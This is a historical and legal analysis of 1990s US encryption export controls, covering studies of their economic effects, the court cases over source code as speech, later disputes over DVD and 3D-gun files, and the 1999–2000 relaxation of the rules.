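American software companies complained throughout the 1990s that they were losing customers because of export controls. Officials answered that those customers had few other suppliers to choose from. Congress, the Clinton administration and industry groups paid for studies of the question. Most of the studies concluded that the controls did American vendors some harm, but some gave no figure and others estimated the harm at up to $60 billion in a single year.

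### The National Research Council committee

In November 1993 Congress told the Secretary of Defense to commission an independent study of encryption policy, including the effect of export controls on American industry. The National Research Council published the study in 1996 as *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. The Defense and Commerce Departments, which both helped run the controls, funded it.

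Kenneth Dam, a former Deputy Secretary of State, chaired the 16-member committee. Its members included Ann Caracristi, who had retired from the NSA; Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public-key encryption; and Ray Ozzie, whose company devised the Lotus Notes compromise. The Council excluded anyone with a direct and substantial financial stake in the outcome, though Ozzie's firm plainly had an interest in the rules.

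The full committee met for 23 days. It heard from government agencies, vendors and trade associations, held open sessions in San Francisco and Washington in 1995, and read nearly a hundred emails from the public. Thirteen members had security clearances and received classified briefings. They concluded that the classified details mattered for particular decisions but did not change the general argument. Officials could therefore no longer say that the committee would have agreed with them if it had known the classified information.

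The National Research Council committee found that the controls had weakened many products sold inside the United States. It also reported that the Munitions List covered programs with hooks, or connection points, designed for adding encryption, even if the programs contained no encryption themselves. The Apache volunteers therefore had reason to remove the hooks from their web server. In 1995, however, the government moved one major vendor's product with such an interface to the Commerce Department's list.

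The controls also made it illegal for a company to hire foreign citizens to design or write encryption for its products, although foreign students at American universities could freely see any encryption source code. The committee noted that in a complex product it was very hard to keep a foreign employee away from the encryption code. The restriction applied even to work done entirely in the United States, and a firm could not avoid it by giving up exports.

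The committee had no similar firms outside the controls to compare with, so its evidence about the domestic market relied on vendors and officials who had reasons to slant their accounts. The finding still deserves more trust than any other in this literature, because people with such different backgrounds agreed on it and because the FBI, which supported the controls, had conceded the point in writing.

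The committee recommended that no law bar Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption. It thought a ban on encryption without key escrow would be largely unenforceable, since users could download foreign programs or encrypt a message before feeding it into an approved device. It wanted to loosen export controls but keep them in place to give the intelligence agencies time to adjust.

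Under its main proposal, companies could easily export products with 56-bit DES, provided they gave the government full technical specifications, including source code if necessary. They could sell stronger products to a list of approved firms that agreed to hand over readable text in response to a lawful request. The State Department would approve a license unless it had a good reason to refuse.

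The committee warned that policy moved too slowly for the market. It also expected DES to be good enough for most purposes for another decade, but Deep Crack broke a DES message two years later.

### Counting foreign products

Foreign availability was central to the dispute. If a customer in Munich could buy an equivalent product from a Swiss firm, refusing to license the American one lost an American firm the sale without keeping encryption from the customer. Establishing foreign availability meant showing that a foreign product existed, that it was about as good, and that buyers would accept it in place of the American one. Researchers put most of their effort into the first point, which is the easiest to show.

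Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, began counting encryption products in April 1993, and its president presented the results to Congress in 1993 and 1994. By December 1997 the company had found 656 foreign products and 963 American ones. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson et al., 1999) updated the foreign half of the list. Lance Hoffman worked at George Washington University, but two of his four co-authors worked for Network Associates, a company that sold security software. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that campaigned against the controls, partly funded the study.

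The team had three weeks to look for foreign encryption products. It posted a questionnaire to newsgroups and mailing lists, including the Cypherpunks list, read trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. By May 1999 it had listed 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most (139), followed by Germany (104).

The total overstates the number of products a foreign buyer could choose from. It is exactly the old 656 plus 149 new entries, so it appears that no product was removed from the list in a year and a half, even though products came and went quickly in this market. Some of the 149 may also have been old products that the team had only just found. In Mexico, for instance, the increase came from finding five products made by a company founded in 1996.

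The products' strength is a bigger problem. The survey found at least 167 products, about a fifth of the list, that used ciphers stronger than DES, such as Triple DES or the Swiss cipher IDEA. Many of the rest used DES, which American firms had been able to export fairly freely since the end of 1998. By the time of the survey, only the 167 clearly offered encryption that American competitors still had difficulty exporting under the rules. Under the stricter limits before 1999, the number would have been much larger.

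The team's conclusion that foreign and American products were "comparable" on average rests on thin evidence. Network Associates' researchers had bought or downloaded a number of foreign products over the years and found good and bad ones among both foreign and American products. Hoffman and colleagues did not report how many they had examined, what tests they had run or how individual products had scored. Their detailed descriptions of nine foreign firms relied largely on the firms' own websites and the business press. Their questionnaire had an optional line for the number of units sold, but the report gives no sales by product, and its count gives every product equal weight regardless of how many people used it.

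Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar tried to repeat the 1999 survey in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016). They wanted to show that a law forcing American firms to build in government access would send criminals to foreign products. Schneier asked readers of his blog and newsletter for entries and received about 600, and the three found the rest in online lists and app stores. They judged quality from marketing material and found no difference in advertised strength between American and foreign products.

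| Count | Foreign products | American products | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Information Systems, December 1997 | 656 | 963 | 41% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, May 1999 | 805 | not recounted | unknown |
| Schneier and colleagues, February 2016 | 546 | 304 | 63% |

The 2016 count also includes 15 products with no identified country. Assigning a country often required judgment. The survey lists OpenSSL under Australia, where its predecessor SSLeay began, although volunteers in many countries had worked on OpenSSL. Algeria's one entry was a free cipher library for Arduino, a small circuit board popular with hobbyists.

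Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey had shown that the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption abroad. A list of existing products can't show that, because it doesn't measure how many more foreigners would have used encryption if American browsers and office software had come with the full-strength kind. The foreign share was higher in 2016, after sixteen years of mostly free export, than it had been under the controls. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the 2016 list, so the later foreign products were not simply survivors from the years of restriction. This suggests that foreign programmers had plenty of reasons to write encryption software besides the gap left by American law, though the comparison is rough because the two surveys used different methods.

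Critics of the controls sometimes cited foreign ciphers rather than foreign products. In *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe (1998) argued that foreign products were at least as good as American ones, partly by naming strong foreign ciphers. But it takes much more work to turn a published cipher into a product, such as a word processor that encrypts its files. The National Research Council committee made this distinction when it concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge.

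### Whether foreign customers switched

The government did its own study first. In late 1994 the President's national security adviser asked the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration and the NSA to assess the world market for encryption software. The two agencies released their report on 11 January 1996. *Encryption rules hurt exporters* (1996), a *Washington Post* article circulated on a mailing list, noted that the report put no dollar value on lost sales.

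According to the press release, which Hoffman and colleagues quote, American software still dominated world markets. The officials said some foreign products labeled as DES were less secure than the label implied. Customers could not check this, so they sometimes chose a foreign product over an American one that only looked weaker. The officials also admitted that the controls may have discouraged American firms from improving the security of general-purpose software. The admission carries some weight because one of the two agencies that made it, the NSA, advised on export licenses.

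The National Research Council committee explained the continued American lead similarly, saying that foreign customers knew the encryption in American products was weak but bought them anyway because the other features were better. The committee expected that to change as more customers needed serious security. It also observed that buyers who compared two versions of a product treated the stronger one as the normal level of security and the weaker one as inferior. A customer who might have been satisfied with a 40-bit product could thus become dissatisfied on learning that Americans had a stronger one.

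Rebecca Gould of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, rejected market share as a test. She told the *Post* that "the day we show lost market share" would be the day the industry started "losing the whole ballgame". This was reasonable, since customers who adopt a foreign system may not come back. But by that reasoning, no current sales figure could count against the industry's forecast.

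The best evidence for her argument came from a subcommittee of the President's Export Council, which advised the Commerce Department on encryption and included members from industry, universities and law enforcement. In September 1998 one of its working groups wrote that "simply counting" foreign products did not accurately measure the effect of the controls. The group worried more that a foreign firm could use stronger encryption to enter a market and then sell other products there. Its example was Brokat, a German company founded in 1994 that sold internet banking software. German banks could not get strong encryption in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers, and Brokat offered it. By 1998 the company had 250 employees and half of the European market for internet banking, while encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue.

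Brokat is a persuasive case because the working group could say what the customers had wanted and why the American products failed to provide it. But the case comes from a niche where customers cared about security more than most people did, and this was the only field in which the group could name a clear example. The group thought many computer users would not adopt serious security until others had suffered large losses.

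Other evidence shows that foreign sellers saw the export controls as an opportunity. Hoffman and colleagues collected advertisements from several of them. Data Fellows, in Finland, promised more security than export-restricted American products. JCP, a British firm, called American exports "crippled". Cybernetica, in Estonia, advertised long keys and no back doors. In January 1999 an Indian government defense research agency warned in a letter that American encryption exports were too weak to rely on, and the official body that received it replied that it might require Indian banks to buy security software made in India. The advertisements show what sellers thought would persuade customers, but none of this evidence shows how many sales American companies lost to foreign ones.

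Some members of Congress wanted the law to allow exports based on foreign availability, which would have made the surveys much more important. One bill, described at a U.S. Senate hearing in 1999, would have let firms export strong encryption immediately whenever foreign products of the same strength were generally available. Clinton's 1996 order had instead freed the Commerce Department from its duty to consider foreign availability. Under the bill, officials would have had to decide what "generally available" meant, and a list of names like Hoffman's would not have been enough to settle that.

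### Forecasts of lost sales

The most quoted figure came from the Computer Systems Policy Project, a group of 13 large technology companies that included IBM and AT&T. A newspaper brief, reposted as *Encryption sales ban costs U.S. $60 billion* (1996), gives the calculation. American firms expected to sell $200 billion worth of computer systems in 2000 and would lose as much as 30 percent of it because of the controls:

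$200 billion × 0.30 = $60 billion

The base is all computer systems, not encryption products, so the estimate assumes that customers would reject whole systems because the encryption was weak. The loss rate is also more extreme than it looks. The National Research Council committee reported that American vendors made about half of their sales abroad. If that proportion holds here, and if the controls cost sales only to foreign customers, the firms would have had to lose 60 percent of their foreign business:

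$200 billion × 0.50 × 0.60 = $60 billion

Keeping the same base and the same foreign share, a lower rate of loss gives a very different total.

| Share of foreign sales lost | Lost sales |
|---|---|
| 60% (implied by the industry forecast) | $60 billion |
| 30% | $30 billion |
| 10% | $10 billion |
| 1% | $1 billion |

The 10 percent estimate has no better basis than the 60 percent one, because nobody had measured how often encryption decided a sale. A 10 percent loss would still have been serious. But in January 1996, after years of controls, American software dominated its foreign markets, so a loss of more than half within four years is hard to believe. The Brokat case supports the industry's choice to apply its loss rate to a wide range of sales, since encryption there decided the sale of much more than the encryption itself, but it can't show what the rate would be for all computer systems.

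In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington research group, published a second estimate. Its main author, Erik Olbeter, called it the first systematic calculation by an organization outside the high-tech industry (Gillogly 1998, *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B*). The lower figure was at least $35 billion over five years. *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* (McCullagh 1998) gives an upper figure of $96 billion, or $140 billion including a key escrow system. The escrow system would thus account for $44 billion, although the government had not settled on a design for one.

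The institute also had a figure for a single year, which shows how much its total depended on the future. FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy*, from an advocacy group, cites it as $2.8 billion to $9.8 billion for 1999. Suppose that the loss in 1998 was no larger than that. The other three years would then have to account for the following:

Low estimate: $35 billion − (2 × $2.8 billion) = $29.4 billion, or $9.8 billion a year

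High estimate: $96 billion − (2 × $9.8 billion) = $76.4 billion, or about $25 billion a year

About four-fifths of the predicted loss would therefore fall between 2000 and 2002. The government lifted most of the controls in January 2000, so the forecast for those years can't be tested. The figures may also measure slightly different things, since FreedomWorks described the 1999 figure as a cost to consumers. Even that figure was several times the American market for encryption products, which the group put at just over $1 billion, so most of the loss must have come from other goods and knock-on effects.

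Lost sales are also a poor measure of what a country loses. When a company sells less abroad, its engineers and capital usually go into something else, and the economy loses only the difference in value. The Congressional Research Service explained this in an analysis of export controls in general. It cited estimates of $500 million to $14 billion for that loss in recent years, though it added that some would put it higher. The Economic Strategy Institute's upper figure averages about $19 billion a year for encryption alone. The 1995 conference paper *Saving dollars makes sense of crypto export controls* concluded that the encryption controls were economically well founded for the United States, though risky in the longer term.

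### What the figures left out

An earlier National Academies study estimated the costs of American export controls in 1985. It counted lost sales and the jobs, profits and research spending lost as a result. Job losses calculated this way are derived from the lost sales, so they add no independent evidence. The study left out indirect effects on research, such as those from limits on sharing technical data and on foreign scientists in American industrial laboratories. Those effects matter most for what firms developed at home.

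The forecasts of the 1990s also concentrated on sellers. A forecast of lost computer sales omits the losses of encryption users, such as a manufacturer that lost a design to an eavesdropper because its software had a 40-bit key. The National Research Council committee thought that American companies had more to gain from using encryption to deal safely with foreign partners and suppliers than from selling it.

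The December 1997 count shows that the harm had limits. After years of strict controls, Americans were selling or giving away 963 encryption products, more than all the other countries on the list combined, so the rules clearly had not stopped encryption development in the United States. The count is much less informative about the products that mattered most to ordinary users, because it treats a security program for specialists the same as an operating system with weak encryption or none.

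The counts also could not include products that firms never started. Hoffman listed products and Olbeter subtracted sales, so neither method could capture a feature that a company dropped after talking to its lawyers. To estimate such losses, researchers would have needed company records of rejected proposals or a set of comparable firms with no foreign customers. The officials who studied the market in 1996 thought that the controls may have discouraged security improvements, but their press release gave no number.

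## The court rulings on source code as speech

Three Americans argued in court that the export rules violated their freedom of speech. Philip Karn wanted to export a diskette of ciphers from a published textbook. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption method he devised as a doctoral student. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Trial judges disagreed about whether the rules were constitutional, and the government relaxed them before any appeals court reached a final decision.

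### Permission before publication

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to punish speech, and it is even stricter about prior restraint, which means requiring permission in advance. In a libel suit against a newspaper, a jury can read the published article and judge it, but under a licensing system an official decides before publication, and the public may never learn what the official blocked.

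In a 1988 case about permits for newspaper racks, the Supreme Court described two dangers in letting officials license speech at their discretion. Speakers censor themselves to avoid a refusal, and an official who dislikes an opinion can hide his motive behind a vague standard. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) had set three conditions for licensing speech. The official must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must be able to review the decision promptly, and the official must go to court and prove that the restraint is justified. The government can also stop a publication that would surely do the country direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but its lawyers did not claim in Bernstein's case that encryption software met that standard.

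The Commerce Department treated posting encryption software online as an export, so a programmer who did not screen visitors needed its permission to publish. Officials saw this as controlling a product rather than licensing speech.

The programmers' argument had five steps:

1. The First Amendment protects the exchange of ideas, including scientific ideas in a notation that few people can read.
2. Programmers write source code for one another as well as for machines, and it is the most exact way to state a method.
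3. Publishing source code is therefore speech.
4. The export rules required a license for it, but they set no clear standard for refusing one and allowed no appeal to a judge.
5. The rules were therefore an unlawful prior restraint.

The government's argument had four:

1. The government may regulate what a thing does, even if the thing also conveys a message.
2. Source code can do something that a recipe cannot. Once a program called a compiler has translated it, a computer will encrypt messages for someone who understands none of it.
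3. The rules controlled source code because of that ability, and they left the same code free in print.
4. Any burden on speech was therefore incidental, and national security justified it.

The two sides agreed on most of the facts. The government accepted that programmers exchange ideas in source code, and neither side disputed that a computer could run the code after compiling it. The judges had to decide which fact mattered more.

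### Karn's diskette

The State Department took 15 months, from March 1994 to June 1995, to give Karn a final answer about his diskette, and he lost two internal appeals. He then sued in Washington, D.C. On 22 March 1996, Judge Charles Richey ruled for the government on every claim.

The Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing which items the government chose to put on the Munitions List. Karn argued that the bar covered only the writing of the list, not a decision that a particular diskette fell under it. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Richey called that reading strained because it would let every disappointed exporter sue. Karn could still bring constitutional claims, which the Act could not bar.

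Richey assumed without deciding that the First Amendment covered the code. Officials wanted to keep foreign intelligence targets from encrypting their messages and did not object to any idea on the diskette, so he applied the lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on burning draft cards. Under that test, a rule aimed at something other than expression can stand if it serves an important interest and restricts speech no more than necessary.

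Karn's best argument was that the rule was ineffective, because the same ciphers were available abroad on the internet and anyone could mail the textbook overseas. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the President's foreign policy, wrote that he would not scrutinize it, and upheld the control without examining whether it worked.

He also found it reasonable to treat the book and the diskette differently, because Karn conceded that using the printed code took more time and effort. The volunteers who scanned the PGP books found this too, but the code in Schneier's textbook filled only one part of a single volume.

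### Bernstein's cipher

In San Francisco, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel reached the opposite conclusion in three rulings. In April 1996 she held that source code was speech. That December, in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), she ruled that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. Authority over encryption exports then moved to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added that department to his lawsuit. In August 1997 Patel found its rules unlawful too, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. She ordered Commerce not to enforce them, but the order had no effect while the government appealed.

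The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one for Bernstein on 6 May 1999. Judge Betty Fletcher's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) gives the fullest account of how programmers use code to communicate. One of her sources was Harold Abelson, the critic of key recovery, who used an ancient method of finding square roots as an example. The method is to guess a number, divide the target by the guess, average the result with the guess, and repeat. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 gives 1.5, then about 1.4167, then about 1.4142. Abelson wrote the method in a programming language to show that code can state exactly how to calculate a square root, which the definition of a square root does not do.

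The State Department controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can practically reverse. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, and his program, Snuffle, demonstrated how to turn a hash function into a cipher. The code took up less than four printed pages. It could not encrypt anything until someone added a hash function and compiled it, so it was a poor example of the finished device that the government said it was controlling.

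Judge Fletcher compared source code to the equations of mathematicians and the graphs of economists. She rejected the government's argument that source code lost First Amendment protection because it could direct a computer. She wrote that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not let officials license speech.

After finding that the rules covered expression, the panel examined the licensing procedure. Commerce could refuse a license if an export was inconsistent with "U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and the rules were no more specific than that. The department had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the President, who had no deadline. An applicant could appeal within the department but not to a court. The procedure therefore failed the first two *Freedman* conditions, and the panel did not need to consider the third.

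The government could not defend the rules on the ground that they covered only exports, because the panel found that the rules defined export so broadly that they could also limit Bernstein's speech inside the United States.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics sometimes communicate in source code, but he thought that most people who received encryption code wanted to protect their messages and could not read it. He thought the government was not targeting ideas, because it let people print the code. Nelson thought Bernstein might still win an exemption for his own academic work, but should not be able to invalidate the whole licensing system. Fletcher replied that Bernstein had submitted extensive evidence of how programmers used code and the government had submitted none to rebut it. Judge Myron Bright joined her opinion but found Nelson's point about function valid,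 and suggested that the Supreme Court might review the case.

The majority described its holding as narrow. It did not decide that all software was speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a machine runs. Netscape and Microsoft sold their browsers as object code. The panel left in place Patel's wider declaration, which also covered devices and technology, only because it could not edit the regulations line by line. The judges assumed that Commerce would have controlled object code even if it could not require licenses for source code. A lasting victory for Bernstein would therefore have more clearly helped open-source projects such as Mozilla and Apache than commercial exporters.

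### Junger's website

Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he worried that the export rules might prevent him from accepting foreign students. In June 1997 he asked the Commerce Department to classify several items, and it answered that four of his five programs needed a license. He could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper without a license, but an electronic version would need one if it contained those programs.

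Judge James Gwin ruled against Peter Junger in July 1998. He expressly disagreed with Patel, as Karn's lawyers told the court in his case (Venable, 1998). Gwin considered encryption source code "inherently functional" and no different from hardware built to encrypt, because most people who received it valued it for what it did.

The Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighboring states, reversed the district court in *Junger v. Daley* on 4 April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that the code's ability to run mattered only in deciding how far the government could regulate it.

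Martin applied the *O'Brien* test, as Richey had, but he required much more from the government. It would have to show that the harm was real and that its rule would reduce that harm directly and materially. National security could still outweigh free speech, but the court could not tell from the record whether it did here. A judge following this approach would have had to consider whether American licenses kept encryption from anyone when foreign programs were available, a question Richey had refused to examine. The surveys of foreign products could then have been evidence in court, despite their weaknesses.

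### What became of the rulings

Patel and two of the three appeals judges concluded that the government was overreaching when it restricted developers from sharing their work, but their decisions did not become settled law. People often say that the courts struck down the encryption controls. EFF, which supported Bernstein's lawsuit, wrote in 2026 that courts had recognized the government's overreach.

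| Ruling | Winner | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Karn, trial court, March 1996 | Government | An appeals court sent the case back in 1997 because the rules had changed |
| Bernstein, trial court, August 1997 | Bernstein | The order against Commerce stayed on hold during the appeal |
| Junger, trial court, July 1998 | Government | The Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling in April 2000 |
| Bernstein, Ninth Circuit panel, May 1999 | Bernstein | The court withdrew the opinion in September 1999 |
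| Junger, Sixth Circuit, April 2000 | Junger | The trial court had to reconsider the case under the new rules |

FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), published soon after the panel's decision, said the ruling would force a change of policy if it remained the law, but called that "a huge 'if'". The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges, and the court agreed on 30 September. Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion, so it no longer bound any court.

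That same month the Clinton administration announced that it would lift most of the controls. It did so before the larger panel could hear the case, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein later challenged the relaxed rules, acting as his own lawyer. In October 2003 a judge dismissed the case and told him to return if the government made a concrete threat against him.

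Junger's appeal had a more durable result, because the Sixth Circuit's holding that the First Amendment protects source code remained in force. But the court did not decide whether the licensing rules violated that protection. *Code as Speech* (Camp, 2001) listed Junger's and Karn's cases as back before the lower courts. Thus no appeals court left in place a final judgment on whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

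In these rulings, the government's position was strong when the judge deferred to the President, as Richey did, but weak when the judge examined the licensing procedure. By 1999 the government's lawyers had reason to fear losing, whatever the larger panel might have decided.

The rulings are much weaker evidence of how programmers and companies behaved. A court hearing a prior restraint case asks whether officials have too much discretion, because that alone can frighten people into silence, so it does not have to count the people who kept quiet. Fletcher wrote that there was "ample evidence" of self-censorship among cryptographers, but her main example, from the National Research Council's study, was that vendors had reason to hide their dissatisfaction with export officials. That concerns criticism of the licensing process and is little evidence of which products the vendors built. Junger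 gave more direct evidence, stating in a declaration for Bernstein's case that the State Department's rules had led him to censor his own publications. But he was one professor, and unusually willing to sue.

### DVD software and gun files

Courts soon applied the idea that code is speech to software unrelated to encryption exports. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), film studios sued Eric Corley, a magazine publisher, for posting a program that removed the copy protection from DVDs. A federal copyright law prohibited distributing such programs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, agreed that computer code could be speech but upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did.

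Files for 3D-printed guns then brought export law back into the dispute. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files in 2012 that let anyone with a 3D printer make a working plastic pistol. In May 2013 the State Department wrote that the company might have exported technical data without permission under the ITAR, the same rules that had once covered encryption. The company took the files down and asked for a ruling, and the department eventually decided that the ITAR covered some of them.

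Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A federal judge in Texas, Robert Pitman, refused to block the controls while the case continued, and the Fifth Circuit upheld his decision. In 2018 the State Department settled and approved the files for release. Rules issued in January 2020 moved control of most such files to the Commerce Department, and took full effect in 2021 after a court challenge. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), Pitman dismissed a second lawsuit against the State Department because the department no longer regulated the files. As in Karn's case, control moved to another department before the courts had resolved a challenge to the old rules.

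The remaining dispute concerned a New Jersey law, not export controls. In November 2018 the state made it a crime to give digital instructions for printing a gun to anyone in New Jersey who was not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. Defense Distributed now screens visitors to its website and refuses the files to unlicensed people in New Jersey and to anyone outside the United States. Its method resembles the checks that Commerce accepted for encryption downloads in 1996.

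Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group, argued that New Jersey was restricting speech. The Third Circuit ruled against them on 12 February 2026 in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment covers some computer code but not "purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use". The plaintiffs had not given the court enough facts to tell which kind theirs was. Their complaint grouped plain text about gun laws with technical design files and did not say which technical files were ready to print. The trial judge had invited them to add details, and they had declined.

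The court set a rule that will make future claims harder, but it did not decide whether any particular gun file was speech. Supporters on each side made the ruling sound simpler than that. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) attributed the loss largely to technicalities and supposed gaps in the record. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), from a group that supports gun regulation, treated the ruling as confirmation that the Constitution allows such laws.

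The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April 2026, as Knapp (2026) reported in *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*. On 10 August the plaintiffs, Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026), petitioned the Supreme Court, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree about when the First Amendment covers code. They want the justices to decide whether code is covered because it communicates something, or only if a plaintiff shows further signs of expression. New Jersey's response was due on 11 September, according to Josh C in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*. A ruling on this question could also affect whether the First Amendment covers the weights of an AI model, the numbers it learns in training.

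Of the three plaintiffs of the 1990s, Karn would have had the most difficulty meeting the Third Circuit's rule. Bernstein wrote Snuffle to prove a point and submitted statements from cryptographers about how they read code, so he would probably have met it. Junger wanted to show students how computers work, which is also an expressive purpose. Karn told the court that his diskette contained comments useful only to human readers, but he had told the State Department in his 1994 request that the software was for people who wanted to build encryption into their applications.

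## Before and after: the relaxation of 1999 and 2000

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would stop limiting the key length of most encryption exports, and the rule implementing this took effect on 14 January 2000. This was the largest of several steps to relax the controls. A year earlier, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) had announced looser controls on 56-bit products and permission to export products of any strength to certain industries.

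### The new terms

The White House fact sheet *Administration Updates Encryption Export Policy* (1999) set out the main terms. After a single technical review, a company could export encryption of any key length without a license to businesses and individuals in any country except the seven that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. Retail products could also go to foreign governments. Commerce Secretary William Daley told reporters that the first of these terms covered 64-bit keys, but the January 2000 rule followed the fact sheet.

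In that rule, the Bureau of Export Administration defined a retail product as one that was widely sold or designed for individual consumers. Its encryption had to be hard for buyers to change, and the product could not require substantial help to install or be customized to order. Operating systems, programs that used SSL and free downloads could qualify, but high-end routers for large networks could not. Diffie and Landau (2000) explained in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that such routers were excluded because national communication systems were the main target of American eavesdropping. Diffie co-invented public-key encryption, and both he and Landau worked for Sun Microsystems, which had fought the controls.

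The rule also reduced delay. A company could ship to non-government customers 30 days after submitting a complete request, unless the bureau told it otherwise. If the bureau had already reviewed a product, the company could lengthen the product's keys and keep exporting it by sending a letter certifying that nothing else had changed.

The September fact sheet did not mention source code, but the limits on it changed during the consultations that followed. On 5 January 2000 Steptoe and Johnson (2000), the law firm of the former NSA lawyer Stewart Baker, reported that selected industry groups had seen a revised draft with looser limits on source code. Under the final rule, anyone could post encryption source code without a review if they sent the bureau the web address, or a copy, by the time they posted it. They no longer had to screen visitors, and they could help foreigners who worked with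 the code. The bureau estimated that each notice would take five minutes.

| Activity | Before the January 2000 rule | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Exporting a retail product with keys longer than 56 bits | License, except for favored industries | One review, then any customer outside the seven countries |
| Exporting other products with keys longer than 56 bits | License, except for favored industries | One review, then any non-government customer outside the seven countries |
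| Posting free source code online | License, or a site that blocked foreign downloads | Notice to the government |
| Sharing encryption technology with a foreign employee in the United States | License | No license, unless the employee came from one of the seven countries |
| Selling non-retail products to foreign governments | License | License |

The change for foreign employees had the most direct effect on work inside the United States, because it largely ended the hiring restriction the National Research Council committee had described.

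### What the government kept

The bureau still claimed authority over published encryption code. It kept such code under the EAR and allowed its export through a license exception, which officials could later narrow. It also repeated its argument, then before the courts, that it controlled encryption software because of what the software did. Diffie and Landau thought that even the notice requirement might be an unconstitutional prior restraint, and a pointless one, because intelligence agencies presumably watched the web anyway.

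Products with an "open cryptographic interface", which let a customer insert encryption without the manufacturer's help, still generally needed a license. This restriction was narrower than the old one on hooks and did not apply to publicly available source code, so a project like Apache could restore the hooks it had removed in 1995. Twice a year, exporters also had to report many sales of products with keys longer than 64 bits, giving the buyer or distributor and the quantity.

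The US government eased the rules again within months. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to several close trading partners. The White House announced a matching change on 17 July. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register that October, removed the 30-day wait and the special treatment of government customers for exports to EU members and eight other countries. It also let exporters classify some products themselves for the first time.

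Later changes mostly reduced paperwork. The Federal Register's *Encryption Simplification* (2008) estimated that a rule issued that October would cut the public's paperwork by 9 percent, saving exporters about $14,000 a year. That implies a total paperwork cost of about $156,000 a year before the rule, though the figure presumably leaves out much of what firms spent on lawyers and product planning. In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* let registered companies export less sensitive products without waiting for a review. In 2021 the bureau dropped the notice requirement for published source code that uses standard encryption methods.

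Some controls remain today. Developers must notify the government when they publish code with non-standard encryption. Many exporters file a yearly list of products they have classified themselves, and sellers of certain products, such as network infrastructure, report sales twice a year. Exports to embargoed countries and some sales to foreign governments still require a license. Encryption designed for military use remains on the Munitions List.

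### Why the government gave way

Officials disagreed about whether they had relaxed the controls. In the White House's *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg* (1999), Attorney General Janet Reno said in prepared remarks that the announcement "substantially relaxes export controls", but when a reporter later asked whether it was a relaxation, she said no. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre also rejected the word, denied that corporate pressure had caused the change, and said his department had written the first draft. He had a motive to say so, because a news agency had just reported that the White House had sacrificed national security to please the technology industry.

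Different pressures probably explain different parts of the package. Online commerce best explains the freedom to sell retail products. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century* (Cohen, Reno and colleagues 1999), a report to the President released that day, said that electronic commerce clearly needed strong encryption and that foreign products were improving. Steinberg said that officials had worked closely with the Computer Systems Policy Project, the source of the $60 billion forecast, and Americans for Computer Privacy, which had helped pay for the 1999 survey of foreign products. But companies had lobbied for years without getting this much, so lobbying alone cannot explain the timing.

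Diffie and Landau also gave a political motive. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley, where the controls were unpopular. The evidence for his influence is circumstantial. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, the journalist Declan McCullagh (1999) noted that Gore was in Silicon Valley at about the time of the press conference, but thought that technology executives cared more about internet taxes and liability for the Year 2000 computer bug. Reno remembered about two meetings with Gore on encryption.

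Congress was also moving toward a vote. Diffie and Landau describe the announcement as a capitulation that let the administration keep control of the details, and say that a new version of the SAFE Act had passed five House committees and was heading to the floor. Their account overstates the agreement behind the bill. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the House Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations Committees reported versions that would have loosened the controls, while Armed Services and Intelligence reported far more restrictive ones, as Intelligence had in 1997.

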